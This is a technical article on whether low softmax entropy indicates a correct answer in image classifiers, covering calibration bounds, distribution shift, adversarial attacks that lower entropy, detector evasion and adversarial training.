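Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence with a single number, so it can only correct a general tendency. If a network is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, the best temperature is a compromise. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling sometimes made the ECE worse. Entropy also depends on all the class probabilities, and calibrating the top answer may not calibrate the rest. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites work in which temperature scaling calibrated the top answer better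 than vector scaling, which adjusts each class's logit separately, but calibrated the individual classes worse.

### The bound on error from entropy

Entropy limits how low the confidence can be. For any probability vector, with entropy in bits,

$$1 - \max_i p_i \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} H$$

*Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) credits this bound to Baladová, to Chu and Chueh, and to Hellman and Raviv. It is usually called the Hellman-Raviv bound, and it is half of an older bound by Rényi.

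Let $c$ be the largest probability, and suppose it is at least ½. Entropy splits into two parts, $H = h(c) + (1-c)H_{\text{rest}}$, and the second part is never negative, so $H \ge h(c)$. As $1-c$ goes from 0 to ½, $h(c)$ rises from 0 to 1 along a curve that bends downwards, so it never falls below the straight line $2(1-c)$ between the same endpoints. Therefore $H \ge 2(1-c)$.

If $c$ is below ½, every $p_i$ is at most $c$, so every $-\log_2 p_i$ is at least $-\log_2 c$. Entropy is a weighted average of these terms, so $H \ge -\log_2 c$. The curve $-\log_2 c$ meets the line $2(1-c)$ at $c = ½$ and $c = 1$. Because the curve bends upwards, it is above the line everywhere to the left of ½, so $H \ge 2(1-c)$ in this case too.

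So far this is only arithmetic on the network's output, and the answers could still all be wrong. Calibration of the whole vector is what connects it to errors. Among images with the same output, the share of wrong answers is then exactly one minus the largest probability. Averaging over all images with entropy $h$ gives

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid H = h) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,1 - \max_i p_i \mid H = h\,\bigr] \;\le\; \frac{h}{2}$$

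The network therefore misclassifies at most 5% of images with an entropy of 0.1 bits. The same limit holds for a group with an average entropy of 0.1 bits, as long as the user picks the group using only the network's outputs. The error reaches 5% if, for example, nine tenths of the images have zero entropy and the network splits its probability evenly between two classes for each of the rest, because it then gets half of that last tenth wrong.

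The limit is much tighter if every image in the group has an entropy of 0.1 bits or less. Since $H \ge h(c)$, each confidence must be at least 0.987, so at most 1.3% of the answers are wrong. Fano's inequality, which caps the entropy for a given error probability, gives a lower limit as well. For a ten-class network with a calibrated whole vector, the limits are:

| Entropy of every image | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error | Half the entropy |
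|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 0.9% | 1.3% | 5% |
| 0.5 bits | 5.8% | 11.0% | 25% |
| 1 bit | 13.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 bits | 33.9% | 75% | 100% |
| 3.32 bits | 90% | 90% | over 100% |

A calibrated network's error rate must fall in a narrow range when entropy is low, but can vary widely when entropy is moderate. The half-entropy bound is of little use above one bit. *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* (Santhi and Vardy, 2006) proves an alternative bound, $1 - 2^{-H}$, which never reaches 100%. It gives 75% at 2 bits and 90% when ten classes are equally likely, both matching the table. Below one bit it is weaker than the half-entropy bound, giving 6.7% rather than 5% at 0.1 bits.

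### Why calibrating the top answer is not enough

Calibration of the whole vector is very hard to check. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) calls errors of this kind notoriously difficult to estimate, and with a hundred classes hardly any two images have the same output. Fortunately, the bound needs less. In any group of images, calibrated or not,

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{mean entropy}) + (\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy})$$

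because the error rate is one minus the mean confidence, plus the group's overconfidence. The half-entropy bound therefore holds whenever the low-entropy group as a whole is not overconfident. A user can test that by sorting held-out images by entropy instead of confidence and comparing mean confidence with accuracy in each range.

A network whose top answer is calibrated can still fail this test, because images with the same confidence can have different entropies. Suppose a ten-class network gives its top answer a confidence of 0.6 on a set of images. On half of them, one other class gets the remaining 0.4, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. On the other half, the nine other classes share the 0.4 equally, so the entropy is 2.24 bits. If the network is right on 20% of the first half and all of the second, it is right on 60% overall, and its top answer is calibrated. But it is wrong on 80% of the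 lower-entropy images, which exceeds the bound of 49%.

A weaker bound does survive. Suppose $N_{\text{low}}$ images have an entropy of at most $h$. All of them have a confidence of at least $1 - h/2$, and so do some other images, for a total of $N_{\text{conf}}$. With a calibrated top answer, at most a share $h/2$ of this larger set is wrong. In the worst case, all of those errors are on the low-entropy images, so

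$$\text{error rate at low entropy} \;\le\; \frac{h}{2} \cdot \frac{N_{\text{conf}}}{N_{\text{low}}}$$

If 6,000 images have a confidence of 0.95 or more and 4,000 of them have an entropy of at most 0.1 bits, the limit on the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. When confidence and entropy rank the images identically, the low-entropy group is also a high-confidence group, so a calibrated top answer is enough for low entropy to imply accuracy. The two rankings were almost identical in Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network, but they can differ much more in a thousand-class network.

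### Low entropy without calibration

Without calibration, low entropy implies nothing about accuracy. Multiplying every logit by a large constant pushes the entropy towards zero without changing the predicted class. For the earlier ten-class output with a confidence of 0.19, multiplying the logits by ten raises the confidence to 0.995 and cuts the entropy from 3.27 bits to 0.06. A network that was right on 19% of such images is still right on 19%, although the bound would suggest an error rate of at most 3%. Dividing the logits by a large constant pushes the entropy towards its maximum, even for a perfect classifier.

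A classifier can be as accurate as possible and still have misleadingly low entropy. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes one that always puts all its probability on the class that is truly most likely. If blurry images of a certain kind are cats 70% of the time and dogs 30% of the time, it labels them all as cats with zero entropy and is wrong on 30% of them.

Training similarly affects the scale of the logits, though less drastically. Guo and colleagues found that large modern networks tend to be overconfident, whereas Grabinski and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are generally less confident.

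### Calibration and ranking are different properties

Good calibration does not imply good ranking, or the other way round. Adding ECE to the comparison of Galil and colleagues' two imaginary classifiers shows this:

| Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1 |

The accurate classifier is perfectly calibrated. The inaccurate one is underconfident by 0.4 on every right answer and overconfident by 0.4 on every wrong one, so its ECE is 0.40 even though it ranks all the right answers above all the wrong ones.

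The inaccurate classifier's scores are much easier to repair. With some labelled images, a user would notice that answers scored 0.6 are always right and answers scored 0.4 are always wrong, and could replace those scores with 1 and 0. (Temperature scaling couldn't do this, since the largest of three class probabilities is never below a third.) Replacing scores this way doesn't help with the accurate classifier, because all its answers have the same score.

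The entropy bound concerns calibration, so it can be uninformative even when entropy ranks correct predictions below errors. With three classes, the inaccurate classifier's entropy is between 0.97 and 1.37 bits when it is right and between 1.52 and 1.57 bits when it is wrong. A threshold of 1.45 bits separates correct predictions from errors perfectly, but the entropy is never low enough for the bound to be of much use.

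Calibration also doesn't ensure that any answers have low entropy. Gopalan and Hu note that a predictor that always outputs the average frequency is perfectly calibrated. With ten equally common classes, it would give every class a probability of 0.1 on every image, with an accuracy of 10% and an entropy of 3.32 bits. The bound holds, but the user has no low-entropy answers to accept. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives a two-class example where the score is always ½, while the true probability is 0.9 for some inputs and 0.1 for others. The score is calibrated and has an entropy of 1 bit, but a predictor that output the true probabilities would have an entropy of 0.47 bits.

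Galil and colleagues found the same split in real networks when they surveyed 523 ImageNet classifiers. The networks with the best AUROC were not always the best calibrated. In DLA, a family of convolutional networks, the larger models had better AUROC but worse ECE. In XCiT, a family of transformers, the larger models had worse AUROC but better ECE.

### Subgroups that the average hides

A network can be calibrated on average but badly wrong about particular kinds of image. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a cancer risk of 60%. Overall, 60% of them have cancer, but it could be that everyone in one half of the group has it and only 20% of the other half do.

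They measure this with the grouping loss. Let $S$ be the score, $C$ the observed frequency among all cases with that score, and $Q$ the true probability for the individual case. With squared error, the distance from the truth splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(S-Q)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(S-C)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-Q)^2\bigr]}_{\text{grouping loss}}$$

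In the cancer example, the calibration loss is zero and the grouping loss is 0.4², or 0.16. Recalibration changes $S$ to match $C$, so it can remove calibration loss but not grouping loss.

Nobody can observe $Q$ directly, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They take images with similar confidence and train a decision tree on the network's internal features to split them into regions with different accuracy. They then measure each region's accuracy on images the tree has not seen. If the regions differ, images with similar confidence are not equally likely to be classified correctly. They applied this method to 15 pretrained networks on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

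Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss. ConvNeXt Tiny was well calibrated after recalibration, but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other. The regions seemed to differ in how realistic the images were or in the type of rendition. Results were similar on corrupted ImageNet images, but the networks showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet images. Since the method gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, the networks may still have had some that the tree failed to find. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) reports the same kind of hidden over- and underconfidence in language models.

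The entropy bound has this weakness too, because it covers only groups chosen by the network's output. Suppose 1% of a network's low-entropy answers are wrong. Those errors could all fall in one twentieth of the images that got low-entropy answers, perhaps the ones taken at night, and the error rate for that twentieth would be 20%.

Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration within each of a large collection of subgroups, not just overall. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) studies a predictor's estimate of its own loss, which is the expected loss if its probabilities were correct. For cross-entropy, this estimate is exactly the predictive entropy. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, a second model can predict a classifier's errors better than the classifier's own estimate only if the classifier violates multicalibration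 to a similar degree. If a separate error detector predicts errors clearly better than confidence does, the network is therefore probably miscalibrated on some recognisable kind of image.

### When the images change

Calibration holds for a particular distribution of images. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out images used to fit the temperature come from the same distribution as the test images, and calibration is not guaranteed otherwise. One reason is that the proportions of hidden subgroups can change. If the low-risk half of the patients in the cancer example grows to nine tenths, only 28% of those with a score of 0.6 have cancer. The score is now badly overconfident, although neither the classifier nor any patient's true risk has changed. A user would need new labelled examples from the shifted distribution to detect this.

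An attack deliberately changes the distribution of images. Goodfellow and colleagues altered an image of a panda so that a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. With a thousand classes, that confidence means an entropy of at most 0.13 bits. On images for which the network is calibrated, 0.7% of answers with that confidence would be wrong. But an attacker searches for images that the network gets wrong, and calibration on clean images does not limit how low the entropy can be on those images.

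## What low entropy says about a standard network's answers

A standard network's low-entropy answers are usually right on clean images, less reliable on shifted ones and mostly wrong under a strong attack. Most of the evidence is about confidence rather than entropy, but the difference matters little for nearly certain answers, which have both high confidence and low entropy.

### Clean images

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the largest softmax probability to detect a classifier's errors. They found that right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones, even though the value is a poor estimate of the chance of being right. They meant the method as a baseline, but according to Kalita and Singh, later evaluations found that more elaborate scores rarely beat it at detecting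 errors.

The reliability of confident answers varied widely among the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues surveyed. The best AUROC was 0.885, for a large vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. One vision transformer reached 99% selective accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% at 80% coverage. At the 99% setting, a user would accept 23,500 answers on the 50,000 standard validation images, and about 235 of them would be wrong. EfficientNet-V2-XL did not reach even 95% selective accuracy at any coverage.

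A better temperature improved EfficientNet-V2-XL's ranking so much that its rescaled confidence might reach accuracies that its raw confidence can't. But 99% selective accuracy is hard for nearly all of these networks, and only vision transformers with certain training recipes reached it at more than 30% coverage. Plex L, a large transformer pretrained on four billion images with the explicit aim of good uncertainty estimates, had an AUROC of 0.877. Eighteen vision transformers pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k dataset had higher AUROCs, including some with only 22 million parameters. Galil and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training settings but found no clear one.

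Of the training methods, knowledge distillation helped most. It trains a network to reproduce the output probabilities of another network, its teacher. Distillation almost always raised AUROC compared with the same architecture trained without it, even when the teacher ranked its own answers much worse. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times (30 in the survey) with random units switched off, lowered AUROC. The survey used the resulting predictive entropy as the score but compared it with plain confidence, so some of the loss may come from the switch to entropy, which also tends to rank ImageNet answers slightly worse without dropout.

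Confident answers are more reliable on easier datasets. Galil and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-18 that classifies about 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If a user rejects the least confident fifth of its answers, about 0.5% of the rest are wrong.

### Checking whether an answer is stable

A confident answer might still be fragile, in the sense that a trivial change to the image would alter it. Kalita and Singh tested whether checking for this catches errors that confidence misses. They made six slightly edited copies of each image: one rotated by two degrees, one brighter, one with more contrast, one with faint noise, one blurred and one compressed as a JPEG. If $S$ is the share of copies that keep the original label and $D$ is the average change in confidence, their consistency score is

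$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

If five of the six copies keep the label and confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.89. Computing the score takes seven passes through the network instead of one, and in practice took 8 to 15 times as long.

They ran 201 evaluations. Confidence had a higher average AUROC for detecting errors than the consistency score in every group of networks:

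| Networks | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score | Cases where consistency did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, only the last layer retrained | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0 of 16 network-dataset pairs |
| Transformers, only the last layer retrained | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 6 of 36 evaluations |
| Trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 3 of 42 evaluations |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0 of 39 evaluations |
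| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0 of 36 evaluations |

The 201 evaluations cover fewer than 201 distinct networks because each network appears three times with different random seeds, and seven of the thirteen mixed architectures are also in the first two groups. Still, the result is consistent, and the 95% interval for the gap in the first group is 0.043 to 0.073. Entropy's AUROC was also close to that of confidence here, at 0.878 on the transformers.

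Kalita and Singh explain the result with a simple inequality. Let $\Delta$ be the vector of changes in the logits when someone edits the image. For the label to change, a rival's logit has to catch up with the leader's, so the movements of those two logits must together cover the logit margin $\gamma$. Two numbers $a$ and $b$ always satisfy $|a| + |b| \le \sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, so a change of label requires

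$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the length of the vector. An image with a margin of 6.9, for example, keeps its label under any edit with $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ below 4.88. Whether a label changes therefore depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on how far the edit moves the logits. A stability check can only add information if the logits of wrongly classified images move by different amounts from those of correctly classified images with similar outputs.

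In 84 of the evaluations, Kalita and Singh sorted the images into ten groups by margin. Within each group, the size of the logit movement barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

In one evaluation from the same study, about 600 of the 1,000 images received a confidence of at least 0.90, and about 15 of those 600 (2.5%) were misclassified. Within this group, the share of copies that kept their label was no better than chance at finding the errors (AUROC 0.508). The logit margin did better, at 0.773.

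Extra passes through the network can help if the user averages the outputs instead of counting disagreements. For the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, averaging over flipped and slightly shifted copies raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.920 to 0.939. Kalita and Singh had predicted that no score of this family would beat plain confidence on clean images, and this was the exception. They suggest that averaging improves the estimate of the class probabilities, whereas disagreement is only a noisier measurement of the same thing.

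The inequality also gives a test for stability that takes little computation. On a set of unlabelled images, a program records the largest value of $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$ over the six edits for each image. It then sets a threshold that this value has at most a 5% chance of exceeding for a new image from the same distribution, and certifies any new image whose logit margin is above the threshold. The chance that a new image is certified and changes label under one of the edits is then at most 5%. In the 84 evaluations, the test certified 23.2% of images, with the share ranging from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10. The network was right on 98.9% of the certified images and 82.6% of the rest. The certificate covers only these mild edits, so it offers no protection against an attack.

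Low entropy is stronger evidence of a right answer than high entropy is of a wrong one, because a network can be unsure simply from lack of training. Kalita and Singh trained one network's last layer for only 50 steps. The network got 79.3% of the images right with a mean confidence of 0.255, so most of its high-entropy answers were correct.

### Shifted images

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) measured the AUROC of confidence on several kinds of shifted image. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test images at five levels of severity, and ImageNet-R contains the paintings, toys and other renditions described earlier. ObjectNet is an independently collected set of photographs, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. The ImageNet-C column gives the range across the noise, blur, weather and digital groups of corruptions.

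| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Swin-B | 0.86 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.87 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.85 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Confidence ranks answers almost as well on corrupted images as on clean ones, and only slightly worse on renditions and new photographs. It ranks them much less well on ImageNet-A, where ConvNeXt-B's 0.70 is the best of the five results and ResNet-50's confidence is not much better than chance.

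A stable AUROC does not mean that confident answers stay equally reliable, because AUROC leaves out how many errors there are. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of a network's right answers and 5% of its wrong ones, and that both shares stay the same as the images get harder:

| Accuracy on all images | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 52% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 33% | 7.7% |
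| 10% | 11% | 43% |

Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in all three rows, but an accepted answer is about 30 times as likely to be wrong in the last row as in the first. The drop in coverage is a hint that something has changed, but it doesn't give the new error rate.

Shin and Kim also looked for information that confidence leaves out. A classifier's last layer computes the logits from a list of numbers called features, of which ViT-B/16 has 768. Small changes in the features alter confidence along only one direction and leave it almost unchanged along the other 767. The same is true of any score that is a single number, including entropy. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their argument shows only where extra information could be, not that any exists.

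Their detector, Canary, removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In what is left, it measures the distance from the new image to its hundredth-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the network's confidence to percentiles $s_r$ and $s_m$, with higher values for more typical and more confident answers, and combines them:

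$$\text{score} = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

The weight $w$, fitted on clean images, was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the five networks, so confidence still gets most of the weight.

Canary's AUROC was at least as high as that of plain confidence in 379 of 385 combinations of network and shift, and the six losses were tiny. The gains were also small. Averaged over all corruptions, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4. Gains tended to be larger for networks whose confidence ranked clean images less well. The largest gain on ImageNet-A was from 0.62 to 0.64, for EfficientNet-B4. Some ImageNet-A images probably have features typical of the wrong class, and Shin and Kim accept that Canary cannot detect such errors.

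Most of the 19 other methods in the comparison did worse than plain confidence. One of them, GEN, uses a generalised form of entropy, and its AUROC on ViT-B/16 averaged 0.799, compared with 0.854 for confidence. This fits Cattelan and Silva's finding that entropy was a weak error signal on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes, Kalita and Singh found almost no difference between entropy (AUROC 0.837) and confidence (0.835).

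### Noise and severe distortion

The CIFAR-10-C average combines very different results for different corruptions. The 14 networks that Kalita and Singh tested were most overconfident on noise, where their mean confidence was 38 percentage points above their accuracy. With that much overconfidence, the entropy bound on error guarantees very little.

The consistency score, which checks for stability, beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC on the four noise corruptions. A version that used only the blurred copy reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the label changes, the noise probably caused the original answer.

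Combining confidence with consistency would help much only if the user knew about the noise in advance. When Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on labelled examples of the same corruption, AUROC on noise rose by 0.13. The gain was 0.009 when they fitted it on clean images only, and 0.002 when they fitted it on every kind of corruption except noise.

Entropy can even fall again as distortion becomes severe. Suppose increasing noise gradually hides a cat and adds a texture typical of frogs. Entropy rises until the two classes are equally likely, then falls as "frog" becomes more likely. The usual architectures don't prevent this. Many networks consist of linear layers and units that replace negative values with zero, which makes every logit a piecewise linear function of the pixels. If the pixels keep changing in one direction, the network eventually stays on a single linear piece, where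 the gaps between logits normally grow in proportion to the distance. Entropy then tends towards zero, even as the image becomes less like anything in the training set. Real pixel values have limits, so no actual image reaches this extreme, but it shows that entropy does not measure how unfamiliar an image is. The overconfidence under noise is consistent with such a fall but doesn't prove it, because it could also arise if entropy rose too slowly.

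### Shifts in how common the classes are

Low entropy can also mislead when the test images look like the training images but the classes occur in different proportions. In the retinal scans that Kalita and Singh used, 47% of the training images show a normal eye and only 8% show drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. The test set has equal numbers of all four classes. A ResNet-18 with a retrained last layer recognised only 12% of the drusen images, and its wrong answers on them were as stable under small edits as its other answers.

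A network trained mostly on normal eyes learns to favour "normal", and this preference is part of its output probabilities. Suppose the proportions of class $k$ are $\pi_k^{\text{train}}$ in training and $\pi_k^{\text{test}}$ in use. If nothing else has changed, the user can correct each logit without retraining:

$$z_k' = z_k + \ln \pi_k^{\text{test}} - \ln \pi_k^{\text{train}}$$

For drusen, the correction adds $\ln(0.25/0.08)$, or 1.14, and for normal eyes it subtracts 0.64. Across all the retinal networks, it raised the share of drusen images recognised from 14% to 53%. The user must know or estimate the new proportions, and the correction worked less well with the estimates that Kalita and Singh made without labels.

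Removing 98% of the bird and cat images from training reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10. The network then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but 82% of the edits left its answers on those classes unchanged.

### How an attack lowers the entropy

An attack that raises the loss first raises entropy and then lowers it. With two classes, the loss and the entropy both depend only on the probability of the true class:

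| Probability of the true class | Logit of the true class minus logit of the other | Loss | Entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.29 bits | right |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.72 bits | right |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.00 bit | tied |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 1.61 | 0.72 bits | wrong |
| 0.05 | −2.94 | 3.00 | 0.29 bits | wrong |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 4.61 | 0.08 bits | wrong |

The attack starts from an image that the network classifies correctly with an entropy of 0.29 bits. As the attack changes the pixels, the probability of the true class falls and entropy rises, peaking at 1 bit on the decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely. The loss is only 0.69 there and can go much higher, so a search such as PGD continues past the boundary, and every further step makes the network more certain of the wrong class. By the last row, entropy is lower than it was for the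 original image.

If the logit gap shrinks at a steady rate as the perturbation grows, the attack must change the gap by 2.94 to reach the boundary and by 5.88 to bring entropy back to its starting value. A budget of more than twice the distance to the boundary is then enough to make the wrong answer look more certain than the original right one. The factor of two is a rough guide because real networks are not exactly linear.

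With more than two classes, a high loss does not force entropy to be low. In a ten-class network, the true class could fall to 0.01 while the other nine share the remaining 0.99 equally, which gives an entropy of 3.22 bits. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains why this is unlikely to happen. If $y$ is the true class,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad \text{for } j \ne y$$

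Raising a wrong class's logit increases the loss in proportion to the probability that class already has. If one wrong class has a probability of 0.40 and another has 0.05, raising the first one's logit increases the loss eight times as fast. If the pixels can influence both logits equally, an adversarial attack therefore raises the more probable class's logit more, which increases that class's probability further. The attack tends to end with nearly all the probability on one wrong class.

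Some attacks, such as DeepFool, stop near the decision boundary. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, so it typically leaves the two leading classes almost tied. Rejecting high-entropy answers would catch many such attacks, but would miss an attack that continued until it reached the values in the last row of the table. An attacker could do this with the same technique and a somewhat larger perturbation.

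### Measurements on attacked images

*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared error rates at different levels of entropy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The error rate rose with entropy on clean images, but for images attacked with PGD it was high even among answers with very low entropy.

Ma and colleagues then tried seven kinds of attack, including PGD, DeepFool and AutoAttack, some with budgets of both 4/255 and 8/255. Attacks that produced a higher loss tended to produce lower entropy on all three datasets. DeepFool was among the weaker attacks and left entropy higher, as expected of an attack that stops near the boundary. Part of this correlation may arise because they measure an attack's strength by its loss, which is calculated from the same probabilities as the entropy. But on datasets with 10 or 100 classes,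 the correlation still shows that strong attacks concentrate the probability instead of spreading it.

Kalita and Singh measured how well confidence distinguishes clean from attacked images. They ran ten steps of PGD against 14 standard CIFAR-10 networks, using 500 test images per run. The table gives the AUROC, and a value below 0.5 means that the attacked images usually got the score expected of a clean one:

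| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Movement of internal features under the six edits | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The network was more confident on a randomly chosen attacked image than on a randomly chosen clean one 63% of the time at a budget of 2/255, and almost 98% of the time at 8/255. This increase fits the explanation that the attack moves images further past the decision boundary as its budget grows.

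Confidence also tends to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones. On a mixture of clean images and images attacked at 2/255, its error-detection AUROC was 0.32. On attacked images alone, Kalita and Singh report 0.10 at 4/255 and 0.06 at 8/255 for four of the networks, using 20-step PGD. Under this kind of attack, low entropy is therefore evidence that the answer is wrong. The attack had probably pushed the few images that the network still classified correctly towards the decision boundary without crossing it, so they had high entropy. The misclassified images had gone well past the boundary and had low entropy.

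Reversing the rule to reject answers that are too confident would work against the attack in the table, since an AUROC of 0.023 becomes 0.977 when reversed. But it would also reject the clean images that the network classifies most confidently. And an attacker who knew about the rule could evade it by stopping the search as soon as the wrong answer was about as confident as a typical clean one. This is possible because, as the attack moves from the boundary to near-certainty, it passes through every entropy that a clean image with the same two leading classes is likely to have.

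The consistency score detects plain PGD much better because small edits undo part of a carefully tuned perturbation. Kalita and Singh therefore also tested an attacker who knows about the score. This attack maximises the loss minus a penalty for answers that change under the edits:

| Weight on the penalty (budget 4/255) | Attacks that change the answer | AUROC of the consistency score for detecting attacks |
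|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

They conclude that an attacker can fool the network or evade the detector, but rarely both. But in the middle row, the attack still succeeds 70% of the time while detection becomes much weaker. At 8/255 with the same weight, the attack succeeds 86% of the time and the detector's AUROC is again 0.67. They tried only one way of penalising instability, and a better attack could do more damage.

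Ma and colleagues' defence uses the low entropy of a network's answers on attacked images. Before classifying a suspicious image, their program changes the pixels to raise the answer's entropy, which should move the image back towards the boundary, and then changes them again to lower the entropy. An additional training task, such as giving the same answer when the image is rotated, helps guide both changes. In one CIFAR-10 test with a ResNet-18, this raised accuracy under PGD to 62.4%, from 51.4% with the additional task alone, but lowered clean accuracy from 84.1% to 78.8%. If the first change does not move the image far enough, the second can make a wrong answer more certain, so low entropy afterwards is not independent evidence that the answer is right.

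### When low entropy is good evidence

Low entropy is good evidence that a standard network's answer is correct if two conditions hold. First, the image comes from the same kind of source, with the same mix of classes, as a labelled sample on which the network's low-entropy answers were nearly always right. Second, nobody who wanted to cause an error had a chance to alter the image. Entropy cannot confirm either condition, because it can be low despite noise, a change in class proportions or an attack. The user has to know where the image came from and who handled it.

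## Why adversarial training lowers confidence

Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident than standard ones, even on clean images they classify correctly. Two mechanisms probably contribute. Large weights let an attacker's perturbation change the logits more, so training on attacked images favours weights that produce smaller logit margins. Training also matches the network's confidence to its accuracy on attacked images, which it often gets wrong. That confidence is too low for clean images, which it mostly gets right. A linear classifier with two classes shows both mechanisms exactly.

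### What an attack costs in a linear model

Suppose a classifier has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the difference between their logits is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, $z = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$. The probability of class $+1$ is then $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The signed margin $m = yz$ is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, and the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$.

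As in the linear example from Goodfellow and colleagues, the worst attack within a budget of $\varepsilon$ moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the damaging direction. Moving pixel value $j$ lowers the signed margin by $\varepsilon |w_j|$, so the whole attack leaves

$$m_{\text{attacked}} = m - \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of $\ln\bigl(1 + e^{-m + \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|}\bigr)$. Each weight now lets an attack reduce the margin in proportion to the weight's size, so a weight helps only if its pixel value differs enough between the classes. Suppose a pixel value averages 3 steps above the midpoint in one class and 3 below it in the other, and the attack budget is 8 steps. A weight $w$ on this pixel value adds $3|w|$ to the average clean margin, but an attack removes $8|w|$. Standard training still uses the pixel value, while adversarial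 training pushes its weight towards zero. If the class averages are 20 steps either side of the midpoint, the weight adds $20|w|$, more than the attack removes, and is worth keeping.

For example, a classifier might have 1,000 of the weak pixel values and 50 of the strong ones, all with weights of 0.002 per step. These are the margins for a typical image:

| Pixel values used | Clean margin | Cost of the attack | Attacked margin | Clean confidence |
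|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,050 | 8.0 | 16.8 | −8.8 | 0.9997 |
| Only the 50 strong ones | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.88 |

Dropping the weak pixel values makes the classifier withstand the attack, but its confidence on the clean image falls from almost 1 to 0.88.

### Why the remaining weights stay small

The disadvantage of larger weights can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying the second classifier's weights by five would raise its clean margin to 10 and its attacked margin to 6. If the classifier got every attacked training image right, larger weights would always lower the loss, and its confidence would climb towards 1 just as in standard training. Larger weights raise the loss only on attacked images that the classifier gets wrong, so those images keep the weights small.

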